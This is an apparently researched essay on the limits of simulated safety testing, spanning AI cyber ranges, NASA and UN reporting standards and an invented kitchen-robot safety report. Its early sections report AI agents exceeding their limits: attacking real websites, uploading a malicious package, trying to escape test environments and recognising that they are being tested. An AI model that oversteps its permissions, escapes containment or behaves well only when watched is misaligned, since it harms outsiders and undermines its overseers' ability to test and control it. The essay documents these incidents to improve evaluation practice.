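AISI's practice networks have no security staff who respond to an attack and no software that blocks one, and agents are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says its results can't show whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. The lack of defenses and penalties may make the agent look more dangerous than it is.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) measured the difference that AI defenders make. Depending on the network, AI attackers succeeded in 41% to 100% of cases without defenders and in 0% to 55% with them. On one network with 15 computers, a defender using Claude Opus 4.6 contained the attack within 48 minutes, before the attacker had taken over any computers. On a network modelled on a business, the defender cut the number of compromised computers by 45% but did not stop the attack.

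Those defenders were watching for an attack from the start, so ordinary companies may do worse than they did. When AISI had agents look for weaknesses in a copy of one of its own systems, with the same defences as the original, a basic commercial alarm system flagged none of their activity. Adding realistic defences to a test might therefore change its result less than *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* suggests.

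Testers have known about this gap for some time. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, described plans for practice networks with defensive tools, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders. In July 2026, AISI wrote that its networks still lacked them. Adding defenders requires someone to set up the monitoring, decide how defenders may respond and define what counts as getting caught. An AI defender also uses tokens, but at $10 a run the price is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

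### Losing the live internet

Until recently, testers could avoid building some environments by letting agents use the real internet. Several incidents in 2026 showed why this is dangerous. On 28 July, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine test with open internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* says agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

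According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a configuration error connected Anthropic's Claude models to the internet during security tests, although their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began reviewing the records.

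Anthropic and OpenAI then restricted internet access. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had cut off most outbound internet traffic, and in October the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that in October OpenAI also ended live access during training of its most advanced models. Those models now use a stored copy of the web, according to *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026).

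A stored copy of a website works well for tests that only require reading. It can contain a booking form, but submitting the form does nothing unless someone has built a working booking system behind it. The copy also cannot show how an agent deals with a stranger who replies to its message, or with a page that someone changed yesterday to mislead it. Agents will meet all of these situations in use, but the situations now go untested because testing them on live websites could harm outsiders. Cheaper computing would not make them testable, though more labour could produce better copies that simulate some of them.

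New safeguards can also cut a test short. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that detects when a model tries to escape its test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This protects the outside world, but testers don't learn what the agent would have done next. If they drop these runs from the results, they lose some of the most worrying ones, as they do when they drop runs in which the simulated physics broke down.

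### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may also work out that its surroundings are artificial. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which it ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside a sealed environment. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of AISI's research history.

An agent that recognises a test may behave more carefully because it expects someone to be watching, or more recklessly because it thinks nothing is real. If it behaves well only when it suspects a test, it could pass every simulated run, no matter how many runs the tester buys.

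## How to report what was not tested

Testers can't cover every situation, but they can say which ones they left out. NASA, aviation authorities and medical-device engineers have had rules for reporting these omissions for years, and the United Nations is introducing similar ones for automated vehicles. Robotics and AI researchers mostly rely on voluntary advice, which covers the runs in a test more than the conditions left out.

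### What NASA requires

NASA developed its standard after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003. Foam had hit the shuttle during launch, and engineers estimated the damage with a model called Crater, although the foam was hundreds of times larger than the debris in the tests behind the model. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) now contains 43 requirements, which in outline take a team through these steps:

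1. The team records what the simulation is for, which decision it will inform, how serious a wrong decision would be, and how closely the results must match reality.
2. It records its assumptions and the limits beyond which the software stops working properly.
3. It checks that the program does what its designers intended (verification), compares the results with reality (validation), and records the range of conditions that each check covered.
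4. Before each new use, it compares that use with the ones the simulation is suitable for.
5. If it runs the simulation outside the validated range, it attaches a warning to the results. The warning gives the limit, how far the run exceeded it, and what this might do to the results.
6. It keeps a record of warning and error messages and explains them.
7. It tells decision-makers about broken assumptions, error messages and known defects. It also gives them an estimate of the uncertainty, or a clear statement that none exists.

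Warnings about the validated range matter because a simulator usually keeps producing results outside that range. Suppose a kitchen simulator accepts any friction coefficient from 0 to 1, but engineers have compared it with real floors only between 0.5 and 0.9. A run on a wet floor with a coefficient of 0.2 will finish normally, and its results will look like those of any other run.

Teams also grade their validation from 0 to 4. The last column applies NASA's levels to the kitchen robot.

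| Level | Evidence | Kitchen robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not enough | A promotional video |
| 1 | The concept is sound and suits the problem | Engineers have reviewed the equations and assumptions |
| 2 | Some important results match a similar system | The simulation matches an older robot |
| 3 | All important results match the real system in a representative environment, over much of its range | The simulation matches this robot in a test kitchen |
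| 4 | All results match the real system in its operating environment, over its whole range | The simulation matches this robot in owners' homes, including on wet floors |

A team may use a more accurate simulator in place of real measurements only if that simulator has itself reached the level the team wants to claim. Agreement with an unvalidated simulator therefore does not count as evidence for any level.

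The standard sets no minimum level, and it is mandatory for a project or contractor only where NASA specifies it. NASA recommends, but does not require, that teams record which aspects of a simulation they have not validated and which physical effects, scenarios and environments they left out of their uncertainty estimates.

A NASA handbook (2026) explains how to apply the standard. It lists settings for a run, including the time step, starting conditions, number of repeats, stopping conditions and solver tolerance. After the run, the team fills in a form with a row for each kind of problem, such as error messages or broken assumptions. In each row, the team records whether the problem occurred, what happened, and why they are going ahead anyway.

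The handbook also covers accuracy that a team gives up to save computing time. The team should shorten the time step until the result stops changing, and count the difference between that result and the one from its working time step as uncertainty. Suppose a simulation with springy contacts gives a peak force of 185 newtons at the working time step, and settles at 205 newtons with shorter steps. The uncertainty is at least 20 newtons, so the team can't claim that the robot stays below a limit of 200.

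### Flight simulators that show where their data end

Airline simulators can give this kind of warning during a training session. In 2009, the crew of Colgan Air Flight 3407 mishandled a stall, and 50 people died. The US Congress then required airlines to train pilots to recover from stalls, but many simulators had little data on how an airliner moves in a full stall. Collecting such data means stalling a real airliner repeatedly, which is expensive and risky.

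In 2016, the Federal Aviation Administration changed its rules for simulators that airlines use to teach recovery from stalls and other upsets. The instructor's screen must now show, in real time, how well supported the simulated aerodynamics are at the aircraft's current angle to the airflow. Engineers commonly distinguish conditions backed by flight tests, those backed by wind-tunnel data or calculations, and those where the simulator only extrapolates. If a manoeuvre enters the extrapolated range, the instructor knows that a real aircraft might respond differently.

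A robot simulator could keep a similar record of friction, speed and contact force, and report what share of each run's time fell outside the range of real measurements. That share would not be enough by itself, because even if only 1% of a run fell outside the range, the collision could happen in that 1%.

### Rules for medical devices and automated vehicles

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40 in 2018 for simulations of medical devices. A team following it states the question and exactly what part the simulation will play in answering it. The team then judges the risk of relying on the simulation, which grows with the simulation's influence on the decision and with the harm a wrong decision could do. A higher risk calls for stronger evidence. The team also has to consider whether its comparisons of the simulation with reality resemble the intended use.

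For the kitchen robot, two simulations with identical settings could need very different amounts of evidence. Engineers would need only modest evidence for one used to choose between two grippers before testing both on a real robot. They would need much more for one that replaced a physical test of the force on a person's hand.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the product is safe enough for its intended use. The standard includes long lists of hazards and conditions for developers to consider. For many of these items, developers must record a reason before leaving one out.

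The UN's new rules for automated driving also rely on a safety case. They come from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules many countries outside Europe also use. The law firm Sidley Austin explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the rules took about ten years to finalise and contain no single pass mark. After the rules were adopted in June, UN News (2026) reported that manufacturers must have audited safety management systems and show that their virtual testing tools meet "strict credibility criteria".

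One of the two new regulations, the one for countries that approve vehicles before sale, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to governments on 30 July, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

The most detailed account of the simulation requirements is *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, by rFpro, a company that sells simulators. According to rFpro, manufacturers must describe what their simulation tools can be used for, along with the tools' limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. They must also estimate numerical error and explain any differences between simulated and real results. These items match much of NASA's list, but here they are part of the file a manufacturer needs for approval.

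Rules for other vehicles already included similar ideas. The European Union has criteria for judging virtual tests of automated vehicles, and the United Nations' rules for driver-assistance systems include an annex on the credibility of virtual tests. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, has published technical guidance on assessing virtual testing tools. UNECE's earlier guidelines break credibility into five questions: what the simulation can do, how accurate it is, whether its data and algorithms are sound, whether its users are properly trained, and whether it suits the purpose.

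The approval authority can run its own tests to confirm the manufacturer's evidence. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposal to explain one paragraph of the draft, allows virtual tests for this purpose but states that they should stay within the scope and capability of the simulation tools. This is sensible, since a result from outside that scope would mean little, but the authority would need a physical test to confirm evidence about conditions the tools can't handle.

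Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* describes R185 as the first global regulation to require coverage evidence before an automated vehicle can drive on public roads. Coverage measures how much of a defined range of situations the tests included. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in this reading. A test program can also reach 100% coverage without testing icy roads if the defined range leaves them out.

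These rules may work better for finding gaps after approval than before. According to meeting records published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the regulations rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use than on strict test methods. Monitoring can reveal conditions that nobody thought to simulate, but only once vehicles encounter them on the road.

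### Advice for robot and AI researchers

Robotics has less formal guidance. Kurtz and Castro contrast the field with aerospace and car engineering, where simulation tools have long had formal methods for validation and estimating uncertainty.

In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), Kress-Gazit and colleagues complained that many papers give a success rate with little information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or the definition of success. They recommended that researchers report all three, analyse the results statistically, use measures besides success, and describe how the robot failed. Their advice was mainly about physical robots, which have no time step or solver to report.

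Later work has done some of this. Badithela and colleagues gave intervals for success rates that combine real and simulated trials, and the RoboColosseum project that O'Shei describes plans to publish its failed runs. Publishing every run prevents researchers from leaving out the bad ones, but it doesn't show which conditions nobody tried.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often robotics papers state their engine settings, invalid runs or exclusions. Reporting clearly varies, as it does for the time steps of the household safety benchmarks described earlier.

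In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues published *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities in AI models. Developers who follow it explain which danger a test represents, how they ran and graded it, and how the results affected their judgement of the risk. A similar report on a software agent would need to state the model version, the software connecting the model to its tools, the limits on tokens and time, and the number of attempts. It should also include the number of attempts that a safeguard cut short and the number in which the agent appeared to recognise the test.

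### Four labels for each regime

A safety report could combine these ideas by listing the regimes a robot may meet and giving each one of four labels:

- "Tested and checked against reality" means that the simulated runs were valid and that real trials in the same regime matched them closely enough.
- "Tested but unchecked" means that the runs were valid but nobody has compared them with a real robot in that regime.
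- "Attempted but numerically invalid" means that the physics broke down in too many runs to support a useful result.
- "Not attempted" means that nobody ran the regime, and the report gives the reason.

Testers should decide in advance how close a match has to be and how many invalid runs are too many. Otherwise they may be tempted to adjust the limits after seeing the results. The NASA handbook gives the same advice about validation criteria.

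The report also has to name the quantity the testers checked. NASA points out that each output of a simulation may have its own validated range. A simulator might accurately predict when a robot falls over and still be badly wrong about the force on a hand. Real trials that measure only falls therefore don't justify labeling force as "checked".

Researchers should give specific reasons for not attempting a regime, such as too little computing power, no adequate model, missing measurements, no time to build the scene, or too much danger in a real trial, so that readers know what would have to change before it could be tested.

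When the robot's policy, the engine or the conditions of use change, the labels should lapse until someone has checked that they still apply. This rule might have helped ispace when it changed its lunar landing site.

### A filled-in report for a kitchen robot

In this invented example, the manufacturer of the kitchen robot advertises it as "Safe in everyday kitchens: no injuries in 10,000 simulated runs". A harmful event means that the robot falls over, drops a glass, knife or hot pan, or touches a person.

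| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy | Version 2.3, unchanged during the tests |
| Physics engine | Version 4.2.1, rigid bodies |
| Time step | 1 ms, fixed |
| Contact solver | Round friction cone, at most 100 iterations per step |
| Check on the time step | 200 random dry-floor runs repeated at 0.5 ms, no verdict changed |
| Computing budget | 1,000 machine-hours, of which 826 used |
| Simulated runs | 10,000 of 60 seconds each, none dropped or replaced |
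| Real trials | 300, on dry floors with nobody nearby |

A second table gives the results. The bounds use the rule of three, at 95% confidence.

| Regime | Runs | Harmful events | Invalid runs | Label | Bound or reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor, nobody nearby | 6,000 | 0 | 0 | Tested and checked (falls and drops) | Below 0.05% in simulation and 1% in reality |
| Dry floor, adult walking past | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | Tested but unchecked | Below 0.1% in simulation, unknown in reality |
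| Wet floor | 1,000 | 0 | 400 | Attempted but numerically invalid | Between 0% and 40% of these runs |
| Loose tea towels | 0 | – | – | Not attempted | Computing: 300 runs would take 900 machine-hours |
| Arm pressing on a hand | 0 | – | – | Not attempted | Measurements: no data on how hands deform |
| Worn joints, weak battery | 0 | – | – | Not attempted | Measurements: no robot is old enough |
| Children in the kitchen | 0 | – | – | Not attempted | Models: no adequate model of how children behave |
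| Toys and bags on the floor | 0 | – | – | Not attempted | Labour: nobody has built the scenes |

The advertised figure is misleading because 6,000 of the 10,000 runs had nobody in the kitchen to injure. If the manufacturer pooled all the runs, the rule of three would give a bound of 0.03%, which is lower than the bound for any single regime and hides the 400 invalid runs.

On wet floors, the simulation may have broken down precisely when the robot slipped, so the 0.5% bound that the manufacturer might prefer to report, based only on the 600 valid runs, could be too low. Rerunning the 400 invalid cases with a time step of 0.1 ms would take about 317 machine-hours, but only 174 remained in the budget. Computing time was therefore an obstacle, though the manufacturer would also have needed to measure the friction of wet tile.

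The 1% bound for real dry floors comes from the 300 real trials, in which nothing harmful happened. Suppose the robot's grip force and stopping distance in those trials were also within 10% of the simulated values, the limit the manufacturer had set beforehand. That would support using the simulator to look for further problems on dry floors, but it wouldn't prove that the real failure rate is as low as 0.05%.

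To estimate the risk across a whole kitchen, the manufacturer also needs to know how often owners meet each regime. If regime *i* makes up a share $w_i$ of all tasks and has a real failure rate of at most $b_i$, then

$$P_{\text{real}}(\text{failure}) \;\le\; \sum_i w_i\,b_i$$

A regime with no checked result gets a $b_i$ of 1, because the tests don't rule out that every run there fails. Suppose 60% of tasks take place on a dry floor with nobody nearby, 25% with an adult walking past, and 15% in the other regimes. The bound is then 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 100%, or 40.6%.

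The 40% figure shows how little these tests can establish about kitchens in general, and is far higher than the rate of harm anyone would expect. It also helps the manufacturer choose its next test. Ten times as many real trials on empty dry floors would lower the bound only to about 40.1%. Three hundred harm-free trials with an instrumented dummy moving past would lower it to about 16%, with slightly less confidence because two estimates would both have to hold. The formula counts all harmful events equally, so a manufacturer might still test a rare but severe danger first.

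The evidence supports a much narrower claim than the advertisement:

> In 6,000 simulated tasks and 300 real ones on dry floors with nobody nearby, the robot never fell or dropped a glass, knife or hot pan. We are 95% confident that it would fall or drop one of these in fewer than 1% of such tasks. In 3,000 simulated tasks it did not touch an adult walking past, but we have not checked this with a real robot. We have no valid results for wet floors. We have not tested the robot around children, loose cloth or objects on the floor, with worn parts, or when its arm presses on someone's hand.

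This is less appealing than "safe in everyday kitchens", and the manufacturer has to decide how to respond, for example by running more tests, restricting where the robot may work, or delaying the sale.

### Objections to listing what was not tested

The manufacturer could list untested regimes forever, so it should start from its own stated conditions of use. If the robot is for home kitchens, the list should include wet floors and children but not snow. The NASA handbook suggests other places to look, including emergencies, unexpected actions by people, repairs, storage, and changes from one condition to another. For example, a robot may walk safely on both dry and wet floors but slip as it steps from one to the other. Injury records, like those behind Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks, can reveal hazards that engineers wouldn't think of.

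Any regime missing from the list should count as not attempted. The manufacturer then doesn't have to name every untested regime, because its claim covers only those it lists as tested. A regime listed as tested can still contain unknown dangers. For example, Schiaparelli's engineers could have listed "parachute opening" as tested without realising that their model left out the surges in force.

A manufacturer could also define the regimes in a way that hides a weakness. If it lists "kitchen floors" as one regime, a total of thousands of runs can hide the fact that only a handful were on wet floors. It should split a regime wherever the physics or the robot's likely behaviour changes, and an outside reviewer should be able to ask for further splits.

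Lawyers may worry more that the list discloses too much. If the robot injures someone on a wet floor, the words "no valid results for wet floors" could help show that the manufacturer knew about the gap. The concern is reasonable, and a company that discloses its gaps may also look worse than a competitor that doesn't. But claiming that the robot is "safe in everyday kitchens" is also legally risky if the company's own files show that its wet-floor tests produced no valid results. A regulator can remove the competitive disadvantage by requiring the same table from every manufacturer. It could also receive the full table in confidence and let the manufacturer publish a shorter one, but outside researchers would then find the evidence harder to check.

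Requiring a reason for every regime not attempted might also reduce the incentive to test only easy conditions. A company that tests only those can truthfully say it found no problems, but omitting an obvious hazard is harder to defend if the company has to write "not attempted: nobody has built the scenes" beside it.

A complete and honest report may do little good if nobody reads it. While Columbia was still in orbit, engineers showed managers a slide whose title suggested that the damage estimates were conservative. The engineers noted that the foam had a volume of 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests, but they put this in the last line, where a busy reader was most likely to miss it.

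The claim itself should therefore include the most important limits, with supporting tables for engineers and regulators. Owners are unlikely to read even a short claim every time they cook. If the robot stops when it detects a wet floor, they don't need to remember that wet floors are untested, but the manufacturer has to test whether the robot detects them reliably.
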